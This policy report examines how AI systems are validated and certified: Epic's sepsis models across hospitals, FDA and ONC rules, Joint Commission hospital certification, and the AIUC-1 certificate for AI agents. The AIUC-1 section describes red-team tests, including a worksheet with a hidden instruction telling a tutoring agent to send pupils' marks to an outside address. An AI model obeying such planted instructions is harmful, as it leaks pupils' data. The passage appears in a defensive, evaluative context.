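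Pupils and parents will not see the bias profile. Napolitano points out that people have no right to know in advance which fairness objective a provider chose or how much bias it considered acceptable. The Irish authority is in a slightly better position. Before first using the chatbot, it must assess the likely effects on the groups concerned, which requires information from the supplier, and send the results to the market surveillance authority. It can also make the bias profile a condition of the contract, and a supplier that has already written one for inspectors will find it harder to claim that the figures do not exist.

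## Hospital AI: judging whether a model suits the place where it is used

A European school authority will soon have to assess how a chatbot affects its own pupils, with little experience to draw on. American hospitals have faced similar questions for years. They also keep detailed records of what happens to each patient, so a hospital can run a purchased model on its own patients and count how often the model was right. The best-studied example is software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Prompt treatment saves lives, so even a few hours' warning could be valuable.

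### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model regularly scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100, and staff receive an alert when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an "area under the curve" (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

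Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 27,697 patients at the university's hospital, who had 38,455 stays between them. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67 per cent). It still flagged 18 per cent of all stays, and only 12 per cent of those involved sepsis. It did find 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics, about 7 per cent of all sepsis cases.

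Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures arose because Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, while the researchers used clinical signs. One of the researchers accepted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but called billing codes imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Epic's figures could therefore be accurate and still mislead a hospital that wanted to know which patients were about to become seriously ill.

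Epic disputed the study, arguing that hospitals needed to tune the model before using it, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. If so, Epic's published accuracy did not guarantee how well an untuned model would perform in a new hospital, and a buyer needed a local test to find out. Other outside tests gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

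### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It uses a different kind of algorithm and replaces billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on suspected infection and failing organs. Hospitals can also adjust it to their own past patients, a step called fine-tuning.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it first. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60 per cent of the cases it could score.

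| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Threshold that catches 60% of scored cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases with no usable score in time | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site and on every measure, which is good evidence that outside criticism can lead to a better product. Its AUCs were close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found in its own tests. The researchers cite a video meeting with two Epic employees for those figures, so a buyer could not easily have looked them up.

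Still, the results in any one row of the table would not be enough to certify the model for all four places. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of Michigan's scored cases. The model has a higher AUC at MetroHealth than at Oregon, but a smaller share of its alerts are right at MetroHealth because sepsis is less than a third as common there. For the same reason, a chatbot's flags were less reliable in a district where few pupils needed help.

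The last row makes the results look worse. In the first hour of a visit, the model can't give reliable scores until a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42 per cent of Michigan's cases, not 60 per cent, and about 54 per cent of Emory's.

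### Why the same model performs differently

The most obvious reason is that the hospitals treat different patients. Wong and colleagues think the new version is better at spotting infections that patients already have when they arrive than those they catch in hospital, which are more complicated. At Emory, 71.5 per cent of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 38.9 per cent at Michigan. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large academic centres, which treat sicker patients and keep them longer. The model did better in the other two systems, which included community hospitals or a safety-net hospital (one that treats many poor and uninsured patients). Four systems are too few to separate these explanations.

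Differences in billing codes can also change a model's apparent accuracy. Hospitals assign these codes to get paid, and some do it more thoroughly than others. A model trained on one hospital's codes has partly learned that hospital's billing habits.

The timing of treatment can also make a model look more useful than it is. The first version counted antibiotic orders among its warning signs. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, the score rises at 12.15, and the patient meets the formal definition at three o'clock. The model's warning would count as nearly three hours early, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis when the score rose. A hospital with alert doctors could therefore find such a model very accurate and get almost no benefit from it.

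For the second version, Wong and colleagues also measured accuracy up to when clinicians first showed they suspected sepsis by ordering antibiotics or certain tests. The AUCs fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. When the model was right, it typically flagged sepsis before the clinicians suspected it, with a lead that ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. Michigan had the lowest AUC but the longest lead, so ranking the hospitals by AUC would give a different order from ranking them by lead time.

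Local routines also affect how useful a model is. A hospital that draws blood within minutes of a patient's arrival gets usable scores sooner than one with a busy laboratory, and testing the software alone would not reveal this difference.

The study has weaknesses. The alerts were live, so they may have prompted doctors to order the tests and drugs that count as evidence of suspected infection, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. Overall sepsis rates did not change after the switch, so this effect was probably small. The researchers also did not measure whether the model saved lives. Accuracy is only part of suitability, because a correct alert does not help if busy nurses ignore it. To find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts.

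To check for bias, the researchers compared AUCs by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those explained by the groups' sepsis rates. This is reassuring, but it does not rule out bias. Even when two groups have the same AUC, a single alert threshold can miss more cases in one of them if that group's scores tend to be lower.

### Clearance for an intended use

In the United States, the closest thing to official approval for use in a particular context is review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which covers medical devices, including some software. The manufacturer states an intended use, which covers the medical purpose, the patients and often the setting. Most AI devices then go through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer must show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale with the same intended use. A new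 kind of device without such a predecessor can go through the De Novo procedure instead.

The FDA authorized the Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, through the De Novo route in April 2024. It is for adults in hospital whose doctors suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. Epic's model, by contrast, scores every adult patient. Hospitals can learn from the ImmunoScore's official description which patients the evidence covers, and Prenosis may not market it for others without going back to the FDA.

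FDA clearance has most of what the school district wanted from a certificate: a named product, a defined use and an independent examiner. But the FDA relies largely on the manufacturer's studies and does not check whether a particular hospital resembles the study sites. A device that performs well at five academic centres may do worse in a rural clinic, where its clearance is still valid.

Many tools never go through FDA review. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with ordinary medical information and give recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for each one without relying primarily on the software. Developers decide for themselves whether their software meets these conditions, much as New York's employers decide whether their hiring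 tools need an audit. Scheduling and billing software is also generally outside the FDA's control. So are most general-purpose chatbots, even though a doctor can type a patient's symptoms into one. The FDA's authority depends on a product's intended use, which depends mainly on what the developer says the product is for.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated alarms for emergencies such as sepsis as devices, because staff have little time to check the reasoning behind them. By then hundreds of hospitals were already using Epic's first model, which the FDA had never reviewed. The agency issued looser guidance on decision support in January 2026.

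### The label that hospitals are about to lose

A second federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), briefly covered some of this gap. ONC runs a certification programme for health record software. The programme is voluntary, but certified software supports care at more than 96 per cent of hospitals, according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*. In December 2023 ONC adopted a rule, HTI-1, that added requirements for predictive tools supplied with that software.

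Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to show users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply. These include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients and known risks, how the developer validated it and how well it performs. Another is how relevant the training data are to the setting where people will use the tool. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

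According to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, the rule covered any technology that learns relationships from data and uses them to support decisions, whatever its purpose or level of risk. A tool exempt from FDA review still needed the label if the developer supplied it as part of certified software.

The rule in effect made a model card a legal requirement. Private bodies authorised by ONC examined and certified the software, but they checked whether it could display the required information, not whether its predictions were correct. A sepsis model with an AUC of 0.63 could have met the rule as easily as one with an AUC of 0.92, provided the developer disclosed the figure.

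In December 2025, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and "fully remove" the model-card requirements. In the same month, the White House budget office told federal buyers of language models to ask for such cards.

The final version of the health rule, HTI-5, came out in October 2026. ONC removed 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It still removed the model card requirement. The source attributes and the risk-management duty both end on 28 December 2026, less than two years after developers had to start complying.

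ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that the work involved discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and anti-discrimination rules. The government estimates that HTI-5 as a whole will save $1.55 billion (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*), though the model cards account for only part of that.

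A large majority of commenters wanted to keep the model cards. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the rule, repeats their best argument, that the cards' main readers were always the staff who choose, buy and check software, rather than nurses. ONC is probably right that few clinicians looked at the cards, but that only justifies no longer displaying them at the bedside, not ceasing to produce them.

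The appeal to the FDA is also weak, because many tools inside health records fall outside its review. Nonalgorithmic points out that the rule against discrimination is the only federal protection left for those tools. It requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use characteristics such as race or sex, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. The label would have helped hospitals do this. They can still write the 31 attributes into their contracts and demand new answers with every update. A chain of fifty hospitals can probably get these terms, but a 25-bed hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard ones.

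### From assurance laboratories to a certificate for hospitals

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians, initially wanted independent laboratories to test health AI on data from varied groups of patients and publish the results. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024), whose authors included CHAI's leaders and federal officials, set out this proposal. In October 2024 CHAI released draft rules for certifying such laboratories. The rules drew on ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, and required laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with developers.

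Critics objected that CHAI's members included large technology companies and famous academic hospitals, which might judge their smaller rivals. The sepsis results suggest a technical objection too, because a laboratory's result would depend on whose patients it used. It would have reported an AUC of 0.82 for Epic's new model with Michigan's patients and 0.92 with MetroHealth's. A network could publish both figures, but a rural hospital would still have to guess which one applied to it.

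CHAI also drafted a model card designed to fit the HTI-1 attributes. A standard form means a hospital doesn't have to read each vendor's documents in a different format. Now that HTI-5 has removed the legal duty, vendors will complete the form only if customers insist.

Since then, CHAI's most visible work has focused on hospitals more than models. In June 2025 it partnered with the Joint Commission, the leading accreditor of American hospitals, to write guidance and create a certificate. The Joint Commission (2025) said the guidance would reach more than 80 per cent of the country's healthcare organisations.

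The guidance itself, Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, appeared that September. It recommends that a hospital ask each vendor how it tested the tool for the intended use, how it evaluated relevant biases, and whether it will tune or validate the tool on a sample that represents the hospital's patients. After installation, the hospital should test the tool regularly, and more often if it influences clinical decisions. It should also ask vendors to announce updates that might require an extra check. These are sensible questions about suitability, but the guidance sets no minimum accuracy or sample size.

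The Joint Commission's voluntary Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certification, launched in June 2026, examines a hospital's governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, performance monitoring, and training and openness with patients. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that the certification does not validate or certify individual AI products. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman adds that it does not evaluate "appropriate use cases". A certified hospital has therefore shown that it has a process for deciding whether, for example, a sepsis model suits its patients, but the Joint Commission has not judged whether the hospital's decision was right.

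Two Joint Commission officials told the trade publication Healthcare Dive how they had made the certificate manageable for small hospitals. They had considered prescribing who should sit on an AI committee, but dropped the idea because some hospitals have so few staff that the chief operating officer also fixes the boiler. Hospitals do need some kind of register of their AI products, but they decide which products their committees should review. When asked about washing machines in the laundry, for example, one official thought they could be left out.

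That flexibility is reasonable, but it makes certificates hard to compare. One hospital might recalculate its sepsis model's accuracy every quarter, while another files the vendor's annual summary.

Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), New Jersey's largest health network, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certificate. It said the award recognised it as a leader in the "responsible, safe, and ethical" use of AI. As with ISO/IEC 42001, an outsider examined the organisation's procedures, but a patient could easily mistake the certificate for an assessment of the software.

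### How many hospitals test for themselves

The best national figures come from *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025), which analysed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. About 65 per cent of hospitals used predictive models, and 79 per cent of those got models from the company that supplied their health records software. Of the hospitals with models, 61 per cent had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44 per cent had tested them for bias.

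The hospitals reported their own testing, and a "yes" could mean anything from a full study to a brief check. More hospitals may test now, since the survey predates both HTI-1 and the Joint Commission's guidance. The pattern is still worrying, because hospitals were more likely to test if they had higher operating margins, belonged to larger health systems or built their own models. The hospitals that depended most on vendors' claims were therefore often the least able to check them.

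Hospitals do not always act on published evidence, either. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used Epic's second sepsis model, but more than 100 organisations still used the first, four years after the Michigan study. Some of those may have tuned it successfully or found that it worked for them, but it seems unlikely that all of them had.

### What a small hospital can afford

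A local test is the only direct evidence that a model works in a particular hospital. It covers the hospital's own patients, laboratory and record-keeping, and can include the alerts that staff ignore. In ISO/IEC terms, it is a second-party assessment. The hospital has good reason to want an accurate result, at least before it has spent money on the model and someone's reputation depends on it.

A small hospital may have too few sepsis cases to judge a model. With 1,000 visits a year and the same 3.3 per cent sepsis rate as the four systems combined, it would have 33 cases. If the model caught 20 of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44 to 75 per cent, so the hospital would know that the model has some use but not whether it is good.

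The small hospital has too few patients to check the model for bias on its own. Even MetroHealth, with 103,818 visits in the study, had only 30 cases of sepsis among Asian patients. The small hospital might wait decades for 30 cases from a minority group, and Epic would have replaced the model several times by then. Checking for bias therefore requires combining data from many hospitals.

Sharing tests would also cost each hospital less. As a rough illustration, suppose an analyst at $75 an hour spends six 40-hour weeks extracting records and calculating results, and a doctor at $150 an hour reviews 200 cases at 15 minutes each. The test would cost $25,500, and a hospital with eight such models would pay $204,000 to test each once. If a central laboratory instead spent $500,000 on a thorough test of Epic's model, and the 731 hospitals using it split the cost equally, each would pay about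 $684.

Central testing also has a weakness, because an average over many hospitals may not describe any of them. A laboratory could reduce this problem by reporting results for different kinds of hospital, as Wong and colleagues did, and showing how much the results vary. A small rural hospital could then look at results from similar places instead of the average. Fine-tuning makes central testing harder. Each of the four systems had adjusted Epic's model to its own patients, so they were not using quite the same product, and the researchers could not say how well an unadjusted copy would work. A central certificate would have to cover the method of adjustment as well as the original model.

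The sensible arrangement is for a central body to measure accuracy and bias on large samples, and for each hospital to check the things that only it can see. Some of those checks are easy. A hospital can run a new model for a month with the alerts switched off and count how many it would have sent. The count would show whether the nurses could cope, and the hospital would not need to establish who really had sepsis. The hospital can also check how many patients wait more than an hour for a blood count.

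Staff can then keep a record of the alerts they override. An example from outside the wards is a pilot in which Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, uses AI to review requests for treatment in advance. In Texas the software approved 62 per cent of requests, according to records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, and described by Nonalgorithmic. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, which brought the total to 84 per cent. Those cases weren't necessarily errors, since software may properly pass unclear requests to a person. But without the record, nobody could have asked the vendors why there were so many.

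## AIUC-1: a private certificate for AI agents

The Joint Commission certifies how a hospital manages its AI but does not test the software. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, certifies the software under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that it launched in 2025. Of the commercial schemes, AIUC-1 comes closest to certifying behaviour. AIUC runs simulated attacks on an agent before certifying it and repeats the tests at least every three months.

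If the supplier of the mathematics chatbot gave it tools to look up a pupil's records, set homework and email parents, the chatbot would become an AI agent, and the supplier could apply for an AIUC-1 certificate.

### Six domains

*What is AIUC-1* (Sigman, 2026) describes the standard's six domains. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm that AIUC authorised to audit against the standard. The right-hand column shows how each domain applies to the tutoring agent.

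| Domain | What the assessment covers | A question for the tutoring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Data policies, access controls, leaks, unauthorised training | Can one pupil see another's marks? |
| Security | Hostile inputs, access controls, monitoring | Can hidden text in a worksheet take control of the agent? |
| Safety | Harmful outputs, human review of flagged outputs | What does it write to a pupil who mentions self-harm? |
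| Reliability | Invented facts, unauthorised use of tools | Does it email parents without permission? |
| Accountability | Named owners, approvals, plans for failures, checks on vendors | Who decides to switch it off? |
| Society | Cyberattacks, misuse, threats to national security | Will it help a pupil write malware? |

The January 2026 edition had 49 controls, according to LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*. An unofficial index, Adversis' *Navigate 51 Requirements Across 6 Principles*, lists 51. The number changes because AIUC revises the standard every quarter. Some requirements are optional. The software company Aguardic counted seven requirements on data and privacy, all mandatory, and nine on security, some optional. Two certified agents may therefore have met different requirements, so a buyer should ask which edition and which optional requirements the supplier's agent met.

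### From scope to report

The supplier first chooses which agent to certify and which tools, data flows and setting the assessment will include. It has this choice because the standard does not define "AI agent", as the security specialist Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The supplier could submit the tutoring conversations and leave out the part that emails parents. According to Sigman, companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, though a supplier that mainly wants a badge for its website might prefer the easiest to certify.

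AIUC then collects the supplier's policies, technical documents and testing procedures and looks for gaps. The supplier might have no rule about which staff may read pupils' conversations, and no filter for instructions hidden in uploaded homework. AIUC helps the supplier write the policy and add the filter.

AIUC then attacks the agent in production to test for invented facts, prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe use of tools and harmful outputs. A tester might upload a worksheet with a hidden instruction to send the class's marks to an outside address. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against the standard, says the testing uses thousands of adversarial prompts.

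An outside auditor makes the final assessment. According to Sensiba, the auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs, as well as policies and records. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's share of the work as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. The supplier receives a certificate and a report of about 100 pages, according to an AIUC founder and a Schellman auditor on a podcast, Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*.

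Sigman estimates that the process usually takes four to eight weeks. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by Fin, a certified maker of customer-service agents, gives four to ten weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months, but the holder keeps it only if the agent goes through technical tests at least every three months.

Quarterly testing is much more frequent than the yearly visits under ISO/IEC 42001, but many suppliers update their agents more often than that. If the tutoring agent changes every month, two out of three updates will reach pupils without a test of their own. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

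In August 2026 AIUC certified aIQ Capture, an agent system built by the accounting firm KPMG. More than 900 technical tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities in the system, according to CFO Dive.

Testers choose attacks because they are difficult, so the results of those 900 tests don't translate into a failure rate for ordinary work. If the tests had been random samples of ordinary use, and the agent had passed them all, they would support a failure rate below about 0.33 per cent. But they covered several kinds of risk, and if 100 of them concerned invented facts, passing all 100 would support only a rate below about 3 per cent for that risk. The finding of "no critical or major vulnerabilities" also leaves room for minor ones, and KPMG's customers would want to know how many there were.

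### What the standard asks about bias and fitness for use

AIUC-1 has a security domain with nine requirements, including attacks by outside testers, detection of hostile inputs and filters on what reaches the agent. It requires much less for bias. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a third party must test the agent for harmful outputs every three months, and bias is one of the outputs listed as harmful.

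A tester could cover that item by trying to make the tutor say that girls are worse at fractions. Lum and colleagues found this kind of "trick test" to be a poor guide to bias in longer, more ordinary tasks. The test would not reveal that a tutor gives language learners far more wrong answers than fluent speakers. Finding that gap takes hundreds of ordinary questions from each group.

The requirement closest to fitness for use is a quarterly test for out-of-scope outputs. It should catch a mathematics tutor that gives medical advice, but a tutor that stays on topic and explains fractions badly could pass. The tests for invented facts are closer to what the school district wants to know, since a confident wrong answer might well count as an invented fact. However, Sigman's account of the scheme mentions no maximum error rate, and without one the district cannot tell how many wrong answers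 a certified tutor may give.

Zeltser warns that paperwork alone, without tests, may be enough to satisfy controls that depend on judgement in the safety and society domains. Buyers should check what the testers did in those two domains.

Sigman explains that AIUC-1 emphasises security because older frameworks already concentrate on accuracy, bias and transparency, while AIUC-1 is meant to deal with the new risks of software that acts by itself. But ISO/IEC 42001, which Sigman recommends as the companion to AIUC-1, also sets no limit on errors or on gaps between groups. A supplier could therefore hold both certificates without having an error rate for language learners.

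The scheme's customers probably explain the emphasis better. AIUC develops the standard with a consortium that includes more than 250 security leaders from large companies. Their first worry about an agent is that it will leak data or obey an attacker, which is a sensible worry when the agent can read school records. A district could reasonably require the certificate to address those risks and run its own test of the agent's teaching.

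### Who holds it, and who audits

The early holders sell mostly to businesses. KPMG's announcement names Fin, the legal assistant Harvey, and the coding tools Cursor and Lovable. UiPath, which automates office work, followed in March 2026 (CIO Influence, *UiPath Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Fieldguide, which makes software for auditors, followed in May (Fieldguide, 2026). The latest is BlackLine, a maker of finance software, whose certification was reported in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

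Nearly all of them announced that they were the first in some category to be certified: the first enterprise automation platform, the first platform for audit and advisory work, the first of the Big Four accounting firms, the first "agentic financial operations platform". For now the certificate helps companies stand out from competitors, which is a good reason to apply and may attract well-run companies. But it also means that buyers in most markets can't yet require the certificate without ruling out nearly every supplier.

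Schellman became the first authorised auditor in February (Schellman (2026)). The accounting firms BDO and Grant Thornton, the security assessor Coalfire and others have since joined. Sensiba held provisional accreditation before it announced full accreditation in November (Sensiba (2026)).

AIUC accredits the auditors of its own standard, a role usually held by an independent national body. *AIUC-1*, published by the software-quality site arc42, accordingly cautions that the standard is a commercial initiative by a single small company.

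Two better-known organisations have associated their names with the scheme. One is the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, which announced in June 2026 that companies in its public STAR Registry could add an AIUC-1 "trustmark" to their entries. The registry records the security and privacy controls of cloud and AI services and makes certificates easier to find. It does not provide the missing independent check, because a company qualifies for the trustmark by holding AIUC's certificate. The alliance also contributed to the standard.

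The second is the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2. In October it announced a joint offering with AIUC. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a SOC 2 examination combined with AIUC-1. The partners present it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). It is still a pilot, and the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy expects the full launch in early 2027.

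The accountants could bring a profession's independence rules and state boards that can discipline members, both of which AIUC-1 lacks. But those rules have not prevented problems with SOC 2. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* describes firms that sign large numbers of reports, often within days or weeks, and warns accountants that accepting referrals with unrealistic deadlines could put their independence in question. "Business risk" is also narrower than it sounds, because falling behind in mathematics harms the pupil, and perhaps the district, long before the supplier loses money.

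### Why an insurer might test honestly

AIUC sells insurance for AI agents as well as certificates. Its founders argue that this keeps the testing honest, since AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused losses. Fire insurers similarly paid for the early work of Underwriters Laboratories because faulty wiring was burning down buildings they had insured.

Suppose, to take an invented example, that a policy pays $1 million if an agent causes a serious loss. A sound agent has a 1 per cent chance of causing one in a year, so AIUC charges a premium of $10,000, which just covers the expected claims. If AIUC mistakenly certifies a weak agent with a 5 per cent chance and insures it at the same price, the expected claims are $50,000 and AIUC can expect to lose $40,000 on the policy. Rejecting the agent would lose AIUC, say, $30,000 in certification fees, so it has a $10,000 incentive to reject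 the agent honestly.

This depends on how many certified companies buy the insurance. If only half do, the expected loss from certifying a weak agent is $20,000, which is less than the $30,000 fee. In this example, AIUC has a financial reason to be strict only if more than three-quarters of weak applicants would buy a policy. The incentive also shrinks if other insurers carry most of the risk. If AIUC kept a fifth of it and every applicant bought a policy, its expected loss from certifying the weak agent would be only $8,000.

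Fees arrive at once, while claims may take years, and a young company that needs to show its investors growth may care more about the fees. But AIUC also has a reputation to protect, and one spectacular failure by a certified agent could cost it far more than a claim on a single policy, whether or not the agent was insured.

The argument from insurance is weakest for bias. An insurer has a reason to look for failures that lead to claims, such as leaked records or a deleted database. If the tutor gives worse explanations to language learners, parents are unlikely to find out, and nobody files a claim. AIUC could be strict about every risk it insures and still have no financial reason to measure this bias.

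### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. Zeltser describes this chain and reports Zack Korman's argument that it creates conflicts of interest at every step. The closest precedent Zeltser finds is the credit-rating industry, where companies paid the agencies that rated them. That arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

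The auditors are separate firms that collect evidence themselves and could refuse to sign, which is a real safeguard. But the supplier chooses the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. They also rely on AIUC for the technical tests and for their accreditation, so an auditor who doubted the tests would be criticising the company that accredits it.

AIUC helps the supplier fix its policies and safeguards, then tests the result. Under the rules for ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, a certifier may not advise its client on AI management. A tester who has worked on a filter has some reason to hope that it works, and knows which attacks it was built to stop. AIUC could remove most of this problem by having a different company do either the advising or the testing.

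Some certificate holders also contributed to the standard. UiPath was a founding technical contributor before it obtained its certificate, according to Shapefin's *UiPath joins Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company as founding technical contributor*. Companies sit on most standards committees and know things that outsiders don't, which makes this overlap less worrying. However, ISO does not issue certificates or sell insurance to the companies on its committees.

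There is little public evidence that AIUC's tests are strict. AIUC and its partners appear to have published no pass rates, no count of rejected applicants and no record of incidents involving certified agents. There is also no public evidence that the tests are lax, and the published descriptions suggest more actual testing than most certificates involve.

### The trouble with TRUSTe

Certificates can mislead. In the 2000s many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of such seals. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Benjamin Edelman of Harvard Business School compared the sites TRUSTe had certified with the findings of SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically checked websites for safety. He found that certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones.

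Edelman repeated the comparison using only "complex" commercial sites, because a shop that collects addresses and card numbers has more ways to mistreat visitors than a recipe page and is also more likely to want a privacy seal. The difference remained statistically and economically significant. A visitor who took the seal as a good sign would therefore have been wrong on average, but the study does not show that the seal made any site worse, or that most certified sites were bad. If 3 per cent of uncertified sites were untrustworthy, a doubled rate would still leave 94 per cent of certified sites trustworthy.

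Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, meaning that the seal appealed most to the least trustworthy sites. Suppose a seal costs $1,000 a year. A famous honest shop gains only $500 from it, because customers already trust the shop, so it doesn't apply. A dubious shop gains $3,000, so it applies if the certifier hardly checks. To make applying unprofitable for the dubious shop, the certifier would have to reject more than two-thirds of such applicants and keep their fees. TRUSTe had little reason to do so. Edelman observed in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that tough rules are particularly unlikely when certifiers earn money for each certificate and nothing for a rejection.

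TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, replying that on average 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. These figures do not settle much. A 12 per cent rejection rate could have removed every dubious applicant if they made up a tenth of the total, but would have let most of them through if they made up half. TRUSTe's better argument was that its standards concerned consumer privacy and informed choice, so a site could meet them and still fail SiteAdvisor's checks. But visitors probably took the seal to mean that the site was safe.

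AIUC-1 should do better than TRUSTe on verification, which mattered most. Edelman's main complaint was that trust authorities issued seals "without substantial verification". AIUC attacks the product, an outside auditor inspects the code and logs, and the tests recur every quarter. A supplier with a badly built agent would find this hard to pass. The insurance also gives AIUC at least some reason to reject an applicant, which TRUSTe lacked.

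Other features are uncomfortably similar. The applicant pays, and AIUC helps weak applicants improve until they are ready for the tests. Everyone benefits if this makes the agents better. But if suppliers can pass by making changes that only improve their test results, the certificate will attract those who need reassuring paperwork more than they need a better agent. New attacks each quarter should make it harder to pass that way, provided that AIUC does not tell suppliers in advance what to expect.

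Letting suppliers choose what to certify is probably the easiest way for adverse selection to return. A firm with one reliable agent and four unreliable ones can certify the reliable one and put the badge on its home page. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, an entry for a maker of sales-coaching software, explains that AIUC-1 applies to "a specific AI system or product". A buyer has to find out which system or product was certified, including the model version and tools, before relying on the certificate.

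Nobody can yet repeat Edelman's study for AI agents. Suppose 2 per cent of uncertified agents cause a serious incident in a year, and certified agents do so at twice that rate. Even with a very large comparison group, a researcher would need about 500 certified agents to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and AIUC-1 probably has far fewer. Someone would also have to record the incidents. AIUC will learn about many of them from insurance claims, so each year it could publish the number of claims, agents insured and applicants turned away.

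## Who may audit and who must: Britain, California, Illinois and the White House accord

AIUC decides which firms may audit against its standard, and no supplier has to apply for a certificate. Governments can change both by law. Since 2025 Britain, California and Illinois have each started building a system of outside assessment, and in September 2026 six technology companies promised President Donald Trump to hire outside auditors. New York City's experience with hiring tools suggests that requiring audits is not enough if nobody has settled who is competent to do them.

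| | Who may assess | What they examine | Who must submit | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's roadmap | Anyone now; perhaps certified or registered professionals later | Whatever the client asks for | Nobody | Nothing required |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Registered auditors from 2029, some with a further state designation | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Nobody | Details of auditors and their methods |
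| Illinois's SB 315 | An independent and experienced third party | Whether a developer complies with the rules on safety frameworks | Large frontier developers, from 2028 | A summary and a redacted report |
| White House accord | An "independent external auditor or evaluator", not defined | Whether safety controls work as intended | Six companies, by their own promise | Nothing required |

### Britain starts with the assessors

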